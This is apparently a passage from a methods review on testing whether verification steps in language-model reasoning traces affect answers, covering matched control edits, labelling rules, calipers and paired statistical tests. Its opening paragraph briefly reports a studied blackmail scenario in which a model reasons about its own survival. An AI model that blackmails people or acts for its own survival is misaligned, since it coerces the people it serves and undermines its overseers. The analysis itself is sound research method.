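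Macar and colleagues developed a measure called resilience for this problem. They resample from the target sentence and find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest to it in meaning. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample again from where the idea returned. Resilience is the number of rounds until the idea no longer returns. In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival lasted only about one to four rounds, and removing them completely had almost no effect on the decision (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects.

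To apply resilience to checks, the experimenter would have to count any new check as a return, however it is worded. A model that adds up the cost in one run and solves the equation again in the next has checked both times, even though the two sentences have little in common.

Keeping only the runs in which no check returned can give a misleading estimate of what happens without checking, because whether a check returns depends on how the run went after the edit. Suppose checks have no effect on some problem, and the model is right in 85 of 100 runs whether or not the experimenter deletes a check. After the deletion, 70 runs go smoothly, and 67 of them end correctly. In the other 30, the model gets into difficulty and starts checking again, and 18 of them end correctly. An experimenter who keeps only the 70 smooth runs will find an accuracy of 96 per cent and wrongly conclude that deleting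 the check improved it by 11 points.

The bias can also go the other way. In the example with the wrong answer of 7, some of the 50 runs that began without a check will have checked later and found the mistake. The runs that never checked will mostly have kept the 7, but they may also be the runs in which the model was least likely to revisit its answer in any way. Some of their errors would then be due to this general tendency, not to the missing check.

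The main result should therefore count every run in its assigned arm, whether or not the model checked again. Medical trials count patients who stop taking a drug in the same way. This result measures the effect of removing a check from a model that is free to write another. The share of runs in which the model checked again should appear beside it for each arm.

To estimate the effect of removing every check, the experimenter can cut the run each time a check returns and resample that step until it is not a check. Runs that get into difficulty then stay in the sample. Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly in a similar way, but their effect measure counts only runs from which the content has disappeared completely, so some selection remains. Repeated cuts also need a control in which the experimenter rejects an equal number of ordinary steps at similar positions. After many rejections,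 the model may be continuing from steps it would very rarely have chosen.

### Whether a gap provokes new checking

Deleting a calculation (the control edit) often leaves later steps without a number they need, while deleting a check (the targeted edit) usually doesn't. If models respond to such gaps by checking more, only the control edit will increase checking. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, argues that gaps do trigger checks, but that false material tends to go unchecked if the model can use it.

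The main experiment gave four models, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, school maths problems whose last question asked for something the problem didn't contain. Each question came with an invented premise, which was either usable in a calculation, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", or useless, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". The smallest model responded that the question was unanswerable in 85.3 per cent of cases with a useless premise and 55.3 per cent with a usable one. The other models showed smaller drops. Adding a premise is only loosely related to deleting a step, and Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a premise from the person asking is reasonable.

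A second test comes closer, because it deleted or corrupted one intermediate value in a chain of reasoning. The table shows how often the smallest model still reached the right answer.

| Position of the value | Deleted | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

The model coped much better with a missing value than with a wrong one, which it flagged only 34 per cent of the time. This shows that a gap can prompt repair, at least in one small model, but it doesn't show that a gap prompts checking, because a model can recalculate a missing number without testing anything. Late in a chain, the remaining text may contain most of what the model needs for that calculation. When Madiraju asked models to judge whether the answer in a worked solution followed, they accepted 78 to 99 per cent of the solutions with a required step deleted.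 Like Napa and colleagues' result, this suggests that models rarely treat a missing step as suspicious, though a judge may reasonably accept a solution if the step is easy to infer.

The model seems more likely to differ between arms in how often it repairs the deletion than in how often it checks again, and the effect of the repairs depends on whether they succeed. If the model recalculates the deleted value correctly, the control step behaves almost like an inert one. If it often fails, as this model did with early values, more answers change in the control arm and the check looks less important than it was. If the model does write extra checks when it meets a gap, those may catch errors that go uncaught in the targeted arm, and the deleted check will look more important than it was. An experimenter can tell which is happening by counting, in each arm, how often the model redoes the deleted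 step and how many new checks it writes compared with the intact reruns.

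## How are matched control edits drawn, and how is the match checked?

A random draw prevents hand-picking only if the experimenter fixes the rules before making it:

1. Divide the trace into steps without changing a character. Pardinas and colleagues instruct a language model to cut each trace so that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce it exactly. Their prompt also allows the model to return only the first part of a long trace, so it is worth rejoining the pieces and comparing them with the original. Otherwise the end of the trace, where checks cluster, could go missing unnoticed.
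2. Label each step by what it does, using only the original trace. The labeller must not see any answers from edited traces, and preferably doesn't know whether the original answer was right.
3. Mark the whole span of each check, from the words that announce it to its verdict. If the check finds an error, the span ends before the model starts to correct it. A check that covers three steps needs a run of three consecutive steps as its control.
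4. Remove the steps that can't serve as controls. These are other checks, backtracking, the opening plan, the final answer line and anything that refers directly to the check, such as "The total is right".
5. Set the calipers, the largest differences in position and length allowed between a check and its control. Base them on how many candidates each check has, not on any answers.
6. Draw several controls for each check, say three, at random from the steps within the calipers. Record the seed (the number that starts the random number generator) so that others can repeat the draw.
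7. List the checks that have no control, with their positions and lengths.
8. Save every edited trace, and only then run the model. Zheng recommends keeping the original text, the edited text, a character-by-character comparison of the two, and the reason for each label.

The third step is easy to get wrong. *Self-Verification Dilemma* finds the sentence that starts a check and takes a fixed-size window around it. This suits the paper's purpose of looking up similar past checks. Using the same window for deletion would leave parts of long checks in place and remove unrelated text around short ones.

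### Four labelling rules

Published labelling rules classify even ordinary steps differently. *Self-Verification Dilemma* uses two prompts. The first gives the labelling model a single step, which counts as reflection only if it refers explicitly to the reasoning itself. The second adds the surrounding text and separates rechecks, which test an earlier result, from rethinks, which change the approach. Pardinas and colleagues use eight labels, including verification, backtracking and "other", which covers non-productive steps such as restatements. Li and colleagues use four: propose, deduce, verify and backtrack.

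*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest rule. A language model labels each stretch of a trace as progress or review, where review includes checking, restating and going back over existing material.

The table shows how each rule would probably apply to five sentences about the notebook problem, all written after the model had reached an answer.

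| Sentence | Self-reference rule | Eight labels | Four labels | Progress or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me check: 30 + 24 = 54." | Recheck | Verification | Verify | Review |
| "30 + 24 = 54, as it should be." | Not a reflection | Verification | Verify | Review |
| "Solving again, 2n = 12, so n = 6." | Not a reflection | Other | Unclear | Review |
| "So the answer is 6 notebooks." | Not a reflection | Other | Unclear | Review |
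| "That total is wrong, so I'll go back to 2n = 12." | Recheck or rethink | Backtracking | Backtrack | Review |

The self-reference rule is a reasonable way to choose targets, because few ordinary steps will pass it, but a poor way to choose controls, because the steps that fail it include the second sentence, which is a check, and the third, which may be one. "Other" is also a weak source of inert controls, because it mixes repeated derivations with true restatements.

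The "review" label is too broad for choosing targets, but the "progress" label looks like a fairly clean source of ordinary controls. Feng and colleagues found that their labels agreed with human ones 90 per cent of the time, and that the model rarely labelled progress steps as review. Most of the errors must therefore have been review steps labelled as progress, so some checks will be among the steps labelled progress.

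It makes sense to use a narrow rule for targets and a broad one for controls, and to leave doubtful steps out of both arms. Zheng also says a written rule should exclude ambiguous deletions, so that nobody can reassign them to strengthen the effect. The drawback is that the study omits checks without a marker unless someone reads and confirms them.

Someone should also read the controls after the draw, without knowing which arm each step belongs to. Pardinas and colleagues give each step one label, for its dominant behaviour, so a long calculation that ends "which matches the total, good" would count as ordinary reasoning even though it includes a check. Reading all 800 steps for 200 checks with three controls each is tedious but feasible.

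### What mislabelling does to the estimate

Suppose that losing a real check changes the answer in a share v of traces, and losing an ordinary step changes it in a share c. If a share f of the targets are not checks and a share m of the controls are, then, leaving aside chance and disruption:

- Measured difference = (1 − f − m) × (v − c)

If the true difference is 10 percentage points, and 10 per cent of the targets and 5 per cent of the controls are mislabelled, the experimenter would measure 8.5 points. If the mislabelled steps are typical of their kind, mislabelling shrinks the difference but can't produce one where none exists.

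Because checks are rare, most of the error from mislabelling usually comes from false targets, which are other steps labelled as checks. Suppose that 530 of 10,000 steps are checks, matching the 5.3 per cent share that Pardinas and colleagues found before reinforcement learning. If the labeller misses 10 per cent of the checks and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the other steps, it will label 666 steps as checks, and 189 of them (28 per cent) will be something else. The remaining 9,334 steps will include only 53 missed checks (0.6 per cent). The measured difference will then be about 71 per cent of the true one.

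Matching on style can make the controls much worse than this. If the experimenter accepts only controls that open with "Wait" or a similar marker, the pool might shrink from 9,334 steps to 200. Perhaps 32 of those 200 would be missed checks, out of 53 in the full pool, so 16 per cent of the controls would be checks.

The formula is inaccurate if the mislabelled steps are unusual. Correcting checks are the main concern, because they are easy to confuse with backtracking and removing one can have a very large effect. In the earlier invented example, removing a correcting check changed the answer 30 percentage points more often than removing its control did, while the average difference for all checks was 3 points. If one control in 20 were a correcting check, the control rate would rise by about 1.5 points, which would halve the measured effect. This is another reason to keep backtracking out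 of the control pool.

Overall agreement with human labels isn't enough to determine f or m. For *Self-Verification Dilemma*, a human expert relabelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with the model on 88.7 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81. In 89 of the 113 disagreements, the model hadn't chosen a label. The expert rejected four of the 422 steps that the model labelled as rechecks. Of the 489 it labelled as rethinks, the expert considered 18 to be rechecks.

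These error rates are low, but the sample included only steps that had already passed the first prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how many unmarked checks that prompt rejected, and those are the ones most likely to end up as controls.

### The matching rule in StrictPRMBench

Zheng's StrictPRMBench gives a detailed example of matched deletions, but its outcome is a process reward model's score, not a reasoning model's answer. The reward model reads a finished solution and scores each step, and no model continues the reasoning after the edit.

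The benchmark compares two kinds of deletion. A necessary deletion removes something the written argument depends on, such as a calculation used in a later line. An inert deletion removes a restatement or comment and leaves no gap in the argument. The final answer stays the same in both.

The inert deletions are needed because the main scoring rule multiplies the step scores. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.45. Without the 0.7, it is 0.65. Deleting any step that scores below 1 therefore raises the product, unless the reward model gives the remaining steps lower scores after the deletion. An experimenter who looked only at necessary deletions would see many scores go up and might conclude that the reward model doesn't penalize gaps.

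Zheng paired each necessary deletion with an inert one by these rules:

- Both came from the same benchmark, either GSM8K or MATH-500.
- Both problems were in the same difficulty bucket, one of five, based on how many sampled solutions to the problem were correct.
- The positions of the deleted steps differed by no more than 1.
- Their token lengths differed by no more than 30 per cent.
- Closer matches came first, and where no step met the limits, the rule took the nearest one in the same bucket.

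This produced 200 pairs per benchmark, and in 399 of the 400 pairs the two deletions came from different questions.

Zheng measured how often necessary and inert deletions raised the product score under each of seven reward models. Necessary deletions, which leave a gap, raised it less often for every model on both benchmarks, by 9 to 41 percentage points. All 14 of the 95 per cent intervals for the difference (necessary minus inert), which allow for repeated questions, lay below zero. Zheng calls this an association because pairing across questions doesn't guarantee equal difficulty or equal total length.

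A second version also matched the pairs on the score of the deleted step, since deleting a low-scoring step gives a larger automatic gain. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 145 and 199 of the 200 pairs remained, and 13 of the 14 intervals were still entirely below zero. The exception was InternLM2-1.8B on MATH-500, where the fewest pairs remained and the estimate was −5.5 points, with an interval from −13.3 to +2.5.

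Many sets of pairs satisfied the second matching rule equally well. Across all of them, the InternLM2-1.8B estimate ranged from −13.8 to +2.8 points, so even its sign depended on the arbitrary choice of set. Drawing several controls per check shows this kind of variation.

An earlier version of the benchmark repeated the comparison with five seeds to address this, and reported the same sign in all 70 results. Zheng has withdrawn that claim because the released files don't record which pairs belong to which seed.

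In a study of checks, a pair that uses the fallback may lie well outside both calipers, so the experimenter should report how many pairs used it and whether the result holds without those pairs.

### The same calipers in a 40-step trace

Zheng could search hundreds of questions for a partner. Within a single trace, the same calipers leave almost nothing.

In an invented 40-step trace, step 31 is a 62-token check, and the model first states its answer at step 27. A length caliper of 30 per cent allows control steps of 44 to 80 tokens. A position caliper of 1 allows only steps 30 and 32, which have 18 and 15 tokens, so both are too short. They would be poor controls anyway because they are right next to the check.

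The table shows what happens as the position caliper widens. Each column keeps only the steps that also meet the conditions to its left.

| Position caliper | Steps in range | 44 to 80 tokens | Can serve as a control | After the first stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| No limit | 39 | 16 | 13 | 2 |

With a caliper of 3, step 29 is the only candidate, so the control can't be drawn at random, and anything peculiar about that step directly affects the result. With a caliper of 10, six steps qualify, but four come before the model has stated an answer. If the control has to come after the answer, only steps 29 and 38 remain, even with no caliper. Step 38 is a restatement, so it is an inert control, and step 29 is the only ordinary one.

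The experimenter could relax the length caliper instead. For the 62-token check, a 50 per cent caliper admits steps of 31 to 93 tokens, but a 31-token control removes only half as much text as the check. A percentage caliper also allows a smaller difference in tokens for short checks than for long ones. For a 20-token check, 30 per cent allows only 14 to 26 tokens, and an experimenter might reasonably allow a wider range.

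The best caliper width depends on the study, so it makes sense to try several on the labelled traces and record how many checks have at least three candidates and how far away those candidates are. For example, a position caliper of 3 might provide enough controls for 30 per cent of the checks, and a caliper of 8 for 75 per cent. The wider caliper is then probably worth using for the main result, as long as the experimenter repeats the analysis on the 30 per cent with close matches. If the two results differ, the distance between the steps may be affecting the answers.

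### When one trace has too few candidates

If a trace can't supply enough controls, the experimenter can take them from elsewhere, at some cost.

| Source of the control | What it shares with the check | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same trace | The problem, the method and the original answer | Mainly position, and there are few candidates |
| Another trace of the same question | The problem and its difficulty | The method, the total length and whether the answer was right |
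| Another question | Only what the experimenter matches | All of these, plus the subject and difficulty |

Another trace of the same question is a good second choice. Feng and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question so that they could compare traces without differences in question difficulty affecting the results. If each of the 15 other traces had two suitable steps, our check at step 31 would have 30 more candidates. The experimenter should take controls only from traces with the same original answer, because a trace that went wrong may respond differently to any edit.

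A control from another trace also needs its own intact reruns. Suppose the answer changes in 14 per cent of runs after the targeted edit and 6 per cent of that trace's intact reruns, while the figures for the control's trace are 18 and 12 per cent. The targeted edit raised the rate by 8 points and the control edit raised it by 6. Without the intact reruns, comparing 14 with 18 per cent would wrongly suggest that removing the check does less than removing an ordinary step.

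Controls from another question should be the last resort, although they allow the tightest calipers on position and length. All controls should come from the same model as the verification steps they are matched to. Li and colleagues deleted a random 10 per cent of the steps from training traces and retrained several models. Accuracy fell more when the traces came from gpt-oss-120b than when they came from DeepSeek-R1, and in a few cases deleting DeepSeek-R1 steps improved accuracy. The experiment measures how much steps matter for training rather than for the answer that follows them, but it suggests that deleting an ordinary step may do much less harm in one model's traces than in another's.

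Feng and colleagues' edits show why a control is worth the effort of finding. They took traces that ended in a wrong answer, cut each off after a failed line of reasoning, and sampled continuations with and without the failed part. Removing it raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. They conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows.

That may be right, but the shortened versions also restarted the model from an earlier point in a trace that was known to fail. Going back a similar distance over ordinary steps might have had some of the same benefit, and the comparison did not include a control for this.

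### Checking the match

Calipers limit the differences within each pair, but small differences in the same direction can add up. The experimenter can look for this with a table of standardised differences, which express each gap relative to the normal spread of the feature:

- Standardised difference = (mean for checks − mean for controls) ÷ √((variance for checks + variance for controls) ÷ 2)

The table below uses invented data for 200 checks and their controls. If a check has three controls, each counts as a third, so that checks with many candidates don't get more weight.

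| Feature | Checks | Controls | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, as a share of the trace | 68% | 67% | 0.05 |
| Tokens | 48 | 46 | 0.10 |
| Numbers and arithmetic signs | 9.3 | 9.0 | 0.05 |
| After the first stated answer | 60% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Opens with "Wait" or a similar marker | 45% | 12% | 0.79 |

In medical studies that match patients, researchers often treat values up to about 0.1 as acceptable. By that standard, the first three features are well matched. The experimenter could fix the imbalance in the fourth by requiring each control to fall on the same side of the answer as its check. The markers are badly unbalanced, but forcing them to match would bring in more mislabelled checks, so it is probably better to report the imbalance and measure the marker's effect separately.

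Pairs can also be poorly matched when the averages agree. If half of the controls come ten steps before their checks and half come ten steps after, the standardised difference in position is zero, although every pair is ten steps apart. The experimenter should therefore also report the average distance within pairs, ignoring direction.

A classifier can find differences in combinations of features that the table doesn't show. For example, the checks might be short early in the trace and long later on, while the controls follow the opposite pattern, yet the two groups could still have matching averages for length and position. To test for this, the experimenter trains a simple classifier to tell which step in each pair is the check, using only surface features such as position, length, punctuation and the opening word. The experimenter should train it on some questions and test it on others.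 Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind using position alone, and their classifier did no better than guessing.

The classifier must not have access to the full text, because it could then recognise a verification step by its function, which is the one difference that must remain between verification steps and controls.

Guessing would be right in about half of the pairs, and with 200 pairs, an accuracy anywhere from 43 to 57 per cent could easily be luck. If the classifier is right 75 per cent of the time, the experimenter can leave out one feature at a time to find the cause. If accuracy fell to 54 per cent without the opening word, the markers would be the likely cause. A result near 50 per cent is reassuring, but a simple classifier may have missed a difference that the reasoning model responds to.

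None of these tests uses the model's answers, so the experimenter can adjust the calipers and redraw the edits as often as necessary before saving them. Adjusting the calipers after the answers are collected could lead the experimenter, even unintentionally, to choose the match that gives the preferred result.

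## How many edit pairs are needed, and which test fits them?

In the example of 200 traces, the answer changed in 12 traces on the intact rerun, 28 after the targeted edit and 22 after the control edit. A test needs more than these totals, because all three arms use the same traces and some answers change in more than one arm. To compare two arms, the experimenter has to count the traces whose answer changed in both arms, in each arm alone, and in neither. Suppose the counts are as follows.

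| Targeted edit compared with | Changed in both arms | Only after the targeted edit | Only in the other arm | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact rerun | 6 | 22 | 6 | 166 |
| Control edit | 12 | 16 | 10 | 162 |

Only the two middle columns show a difference between the arms. Statisticians call these traces discordant pairs, and McNemar's test uses nothing else. If both arms were equally likely to change an answer, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about half would fall on each side. The exact version of the test calculates how often fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

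- p = 2 × the probability of getting the smaller count or fewer in (b + c) fair tosses, where b and c are the two discordant counts

For the comparison with the intact rerun, the probability that 28 fair coin tosses split 22 to 6 or more unevenly is about 0.004. For the comparison with the control edit, the probability that 26 tosses split 16 to 10 or more unevenly is about 0.33. The targeted edits therefore changed more answers than chance would explain, but there is little evidence that they changed more than the control edits.

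The number of discordant pairs limits what the test can show, however many traces there are. In one comparison of two rules for combining step scores, Zheng had 397 questions but only five discordant ones. All five fell on the same side, but the exact test still gave p = 0.0625, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. The same test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the 5 per cent level. A bootstrap interval for the same data excluded zero, and Zheng reports both results.

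Six changed outcomes can be enough to mislead. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) edited the weights of a model that controls a simulated robot, and also reran the unedited model from the same starting points. On one task, the unedited model succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts the first time and 8 of 16 the second. Six attempts went from success to failure and none went the other way, so p was 0.03 even though nothing had changed. If the model had been edited between those runs, the edit would have appeared to cause the drop.

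The exact test is also slightly conservative. In simulations in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), it typically detected a real difference 76 per cent of the time, when the target was 80 per cent. A variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, did so 79 per cent of the time. For the control comparison, mid-p gives a p-value of 0.25, while the exact test gives 0.33. Either test is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the answers.

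A study that makes several comparisons also needs to correct its p-values for multiple testing. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses exact McNemar tests for 40 paired comparisons and adjusts the p-values by Holm's method. This method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With the two comparisons here, the p-value of 0.004 becomes about 0.007.

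### The smallest detectable difference

A pair scores +1 if the answer changed only after the targeted edit, −1 if it changed only after the control edit, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the rate of answer changes after targeted edits minus the rate after control edits. When that difference is small, the variance of the scores is close to d, the share of discordant pairs (those scoring +1 or −1), so the standard error of the average over n pairs is about √(d/n).

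A difference reaches the 5 per cent level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To get past that line in 80 per cent of experiments, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So:

- Smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

In the control comparison, d is 26/200, or 13 per cent, so 200 pairs can detect a difference of about 7 percentage points. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,130 pairs. The formula matches the figures Abbas and Seraj report for 30 per cent discordant pairs, where 32, 64, 128 and 256 pairs detect differences of about 27, 19, 14 and 10 points. For a 1 per cent significance level, *PolyRoute* (2026) uses 3.42 instead of 2.8, which would raise the 1,130 pairs to about 1,690.

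| Pairs | 5% discordant | 13% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 points | 7.1 points | 10.8 points |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1,130 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 2,500 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the detectable difference depends on the particular comparison, so sample size alone does not determine it. Smaller effects can still be detected, but they are missed more often than found. A pilot of perhaps 100 traces gives a usable estimate of d.

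Studies of small effects use samples of this size. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for hidden biases in models' decisions with 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs per concept, and 5 to 20 per cent of the pairs were discordant. The median effect it detected was 3.1 points.

Many power calculators assume two separate samples, so their output can be misleading for edit pairs. Kotawala shows that a common way of adapting their output to paired data gives 515 pairs in a case that needs 1,028.

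Testing a larger effect often takes less work. In the earlier breakdown, removing a correcting check changed the answer 30 points more often than its control did. If 40 per cent of those pairs were discordant, roughly 35 correcting checks would be enough. Detecting the 3-point average across all kinds of checks would take more than a thousand. With one correcting check in ten, finding 35 means labelling about 350 checks, but the model has to be run on far fewer edits.

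### More continuations or more traces?

With one continuation per edit, part of the noise comes from the model's random choice of words. Sampling many continuations and averaging them reduces that part. It doesn't reduce the other part, which comes from real differences between traces, since removing a check may matter in one trace and not in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two in comparisons between models. For edits, with K continuations in each arm:

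- Variance of the average difference = (variance between traces + sampling variance ÷ K) ÷ number of traces

Suppose the variance of 0.13 in our example consists of 0.03 between traces and 0.10 from sampling. Ten continuations per edit lower the total to 0.04, so 200 traces can detect a difference of 4.0 points instead of 7.1. Even with unlimited continuations, 200 traces could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 3.4 points.

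If the experimenter has plenty of labelled traces, new traces are the better use of each continuation, because they reduce both parts. Extra continuations are worthwhile when traces are expensive to prepare, as they are when someone has to read every check and control. The most economical number is:

- K = √(cost of preparing a trace ÷ cost of one continuation in each arm × sampling variance ÷ variance between traces)

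If preparing a trace takes as much work as generating 30 such pairs of continuations, K is √(30 × 0.10/0.03), or 10. If it takes as much work as generating one pair, K is about 2.

Wang's measurements suggest that sampling often adds more noise than differences between questions do. On MATH-500, the standard error from differences between questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. But on a coding benchmark at a low temperature, which makes the model's word choices less random, differences between questions added more noise. The same may be true for edits late in a trace, because their continuations tend to agree, so the pilot should include a few repeated continuations.

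Treating ten continuations from each of 200 traces as 2,000 independent pairs would understate the standard error in this example, giving 0.8 points instead of 1.4. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids this error by keeping all the answers to a question together when it calculates an interval.

### Averaging several controls

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no outcome per arm, so it no longer fits when a check has three controls. Instead, the experimenter calculates a score for each check:

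- Score = change rate after the targeted edit − average change rate after its controls

If the answer changes after the targeted edit and after one of three control edits, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Each check contributes one score, however many controls it has. Counting the three controls as three pairs would use the same targeted result three times and make the experiment look larger than it is.

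Averaging several controls has a limited benefit because it reduces noise only in the control arm. If the sampling variance of 0.10 comes equally from both arms, three controls reduce it to 0.067, and the detectable difference with 200 traces falls from 7.1 to about 6.2 points. One continuation from each of three controls is better than three continuations from a single control, because it also averages out variation from which step was drawn. Random and inert controls need separate averages.

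A paired bootstrap can replace McNemar's test for these scores. The experimenter draws 200 checks with replacement from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their scores. After 10,000 repetitions, the range covering the middle 95 per cent of the averages is the 95 per cent confidence interval.

### Why to resample questions

That procedure assumes each check comes from a different question. If several come from the same question, their results tend to be correlated, because a model that is unsure of the answer may change it after almost any edit. The experimenter should then draw whole questions, keeping all of each question's checks, controls and continuations together.

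In Zheng's benchmark, where one question supplied up to 22 deletions, resampling questions instead of pairs made the intervals 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide. An interval 1.5 times as wide corresponds to having fewer than half as many independent pairs. The increase was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals in groups that share the same background literature. Resampling groups made its intervals 11 to 27 per cent wider.

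Kotawala gives a formula for planning:

- Design effect = 1 + (average number of checks per question − 1) × the correlation between scores from the same question

Suppose 200 checks come from 40 questions, five from each, with a correlation of 0.2 between checks from the same question. The design effect is 1.8, so the 200 checks give about as much information as 111 independent ones, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 7.1 to 9.6 points. Taking one or two checks from each of many questions is therefore much better than taking 20 from each of ten.

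The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are too few questions, and questions that look different may be copies of each other. In one part of *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), 24 problems were relabelled versions of only three. The paper treats three groups as too few to resample and doesn't generalise beyond them. The same problem arises when edits to checks are tested on maths benchmarks built from templates.

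### When the difference is not significant

The p-value of 0.33 does not show that the checks were idle. The 95 per cent interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −2 to +8 points, so it includes no difference at all and also a difference larger than the rate at which answers change by chance. If the true difference were 5 points, an experiment with 200 pairs would miss it about half the time. (The effect in such a calculation should come from outside the data. Power calculated at the observed difference only repeats the p-value in another form.)

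The experimenter needs an equivalence test to argue that checks matter no more than control steps. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, say 2 percentage points either way, then tests whether the difference is above −2 and whether it is below +2, each at the 5 per cent level. Both tests succeed when the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. In the example, that interval runs from about −1 to +7 points, so the experimenter can conclude neither that there is a difference nor that the two are equivalent.

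Experimenters have to set the equivalence margin before the model produces any answers, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough to show equivalence. Zheng declines to claim that two scoring rules are equivalent, partly because nobody had declared a margin. The rules picked correct answers to 372 and 369 of 500 questions, but the interval still allowed a 2-point advantage for one of them.

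For an 80 per cent chance of success when the true difference is zero:

- Pairs needed ≈ 8.6 × d ÷ margin²

With 13 per cent discordance, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,240 pairs and a margin of 2 points about 2,800. The 200 traces are enough only for a margin of about 7.5 points, which is nearly as large as the effect of the targeted edit. When several checks come from one question, the number of pairs must be multiplied by the design effect, and the 90 per cent interval should come from resampling questions.

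Even a successful equivalence test shows only that checks and control steps have similar effects, and the control steps may affect the answer too. A dispute about scientific productivity raises the same issue. An earlier study found that researchers published more after they began using language models, and it dated the start of use from the first paper that a detector flagged. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet replaced the detector with uninformative flags, some of them random, and found a similar rise. They argued that the dating rule alone could produce the pattern, because the month before a first flag necessarily has no flagged papers and so tends to have few papers.

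Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, reply that such a match does not prove that there is no effect. Researchers with more papers are more likely to receive any flag, including a random one, so if language models raise output, the random flags will mark many of the real users and reproduce part of the real effect. Users were over-represented in the placebo groups by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. When the random flag marked papers at the same rate as the detector, output after the detector's date was still about 13 per cent higher. Their objection to the placebo is valid even though they are defending their own earlier result, which they don't claim is causal.

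Control edits that remove useful calculations can affect answers as much as edits to verification steps do, even if the verification steps matter. A claim that verification steps don't affect answers therefore needs an equivalence test against control edits that don't affect answers themselves, with enough edit pairs for the chosen equivalence margin.

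## What have intervention studies found about verification steps, and which controls did they use?

Researchers have deleted steps from reasoning traces, changed the numbers in steps, replaced steps with text from other problems and cut traces off next to a step. Few of these experiments were designed to study checks. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (*How Much Thinking is Enough?*, 2026) deleted single steps of every kind to measure how often the answer changed. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, 2026) deleted different numbers of reflective steps and trained other models on the shortened traces. The table lists these two studies with the others that bear most directly on checks. The evidence in the last row is observational.

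| Study | What the researchers changed | Control | Main result | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Deleted one step of any kind | None | 0 to 8.9% of deletions changed the answer | The remaining text still gives the answer |
| *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* | Altered the numbers in a step | The same step unaltered | 12% and 21% of checks had almost no effect, in two models | Ordinary steps may have as little effect |
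| *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, cuts | Cut the trace where the answer seemed settled | Cuts one or two steps away, and at random | Accuracy 2.8 and 7.8 points higher than with the control cuts | The choice of step favoured right answers |
| *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, borrowed text | Replaced such a step with text from another problem | The same change to a nearby step, and to a random one | Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, against 2.0 and 2.1 | Opposite effects on different tasks |
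| Lyu and colleagues | Deleted many reflective steps from training traces | Equally many steps deleted, fewer of them reflective | Differences of about 2 points or less, in both directions | Most tagged steps may not be checks |
| Feng and colleagues | Removed a failed line of reasoning | None that went back equally far | Accuracy 8 to 14 points higher | The model restarted from an earlier point |
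| Lee and colleagues | Nothing | None | 64% of steps correct before a correction, 84% after | Any second attempt might be better |

No comparison in the table both deletes labelled checks and matches its controls on position, length and style. The borrowed-text test comes closest to matching position, and Lyu and colleagues' test comes closest in the kind of step it deletes.

### How rarely a single deletion changes the answer

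Zhai and colleagues took traces that had ended in the right answer, deleted one step at a time and had a judge answer from the remaining steps, much as in a forced answer. For most of their measurements, the judge was the model that wrote the trace, and GPT-4o-mini served as an outside comparison, but their account of the deletion results doesn't specify which model was the judge. Of 11,549 deletions, 205 (1.8 per cent) turned a right answer into a wrong one.

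| Model | Changed answers, GSM8K | Changed answers, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 698 | 62 of 743 (8%) |
| QwQ-32B | 38 of 1,240 (3%) | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11 of 248 (4%) | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76 of 856 (9%) | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) |

The rates are lower on the harder benchmark for three of the four models. Zhai and colleagues suggest that each step matters less in a longer trace, but DeepSeek-R1's rate is higher on the harder benchmark. Judging by its average trace length, its 743 steps on MATH-500 come from only about 35 traces, so three traces with unstable answers could account for all 62 changes. Zhai and colleagues report no reruns of the intact traces for this test, so we can't tell whether those answers would have varied anyway.

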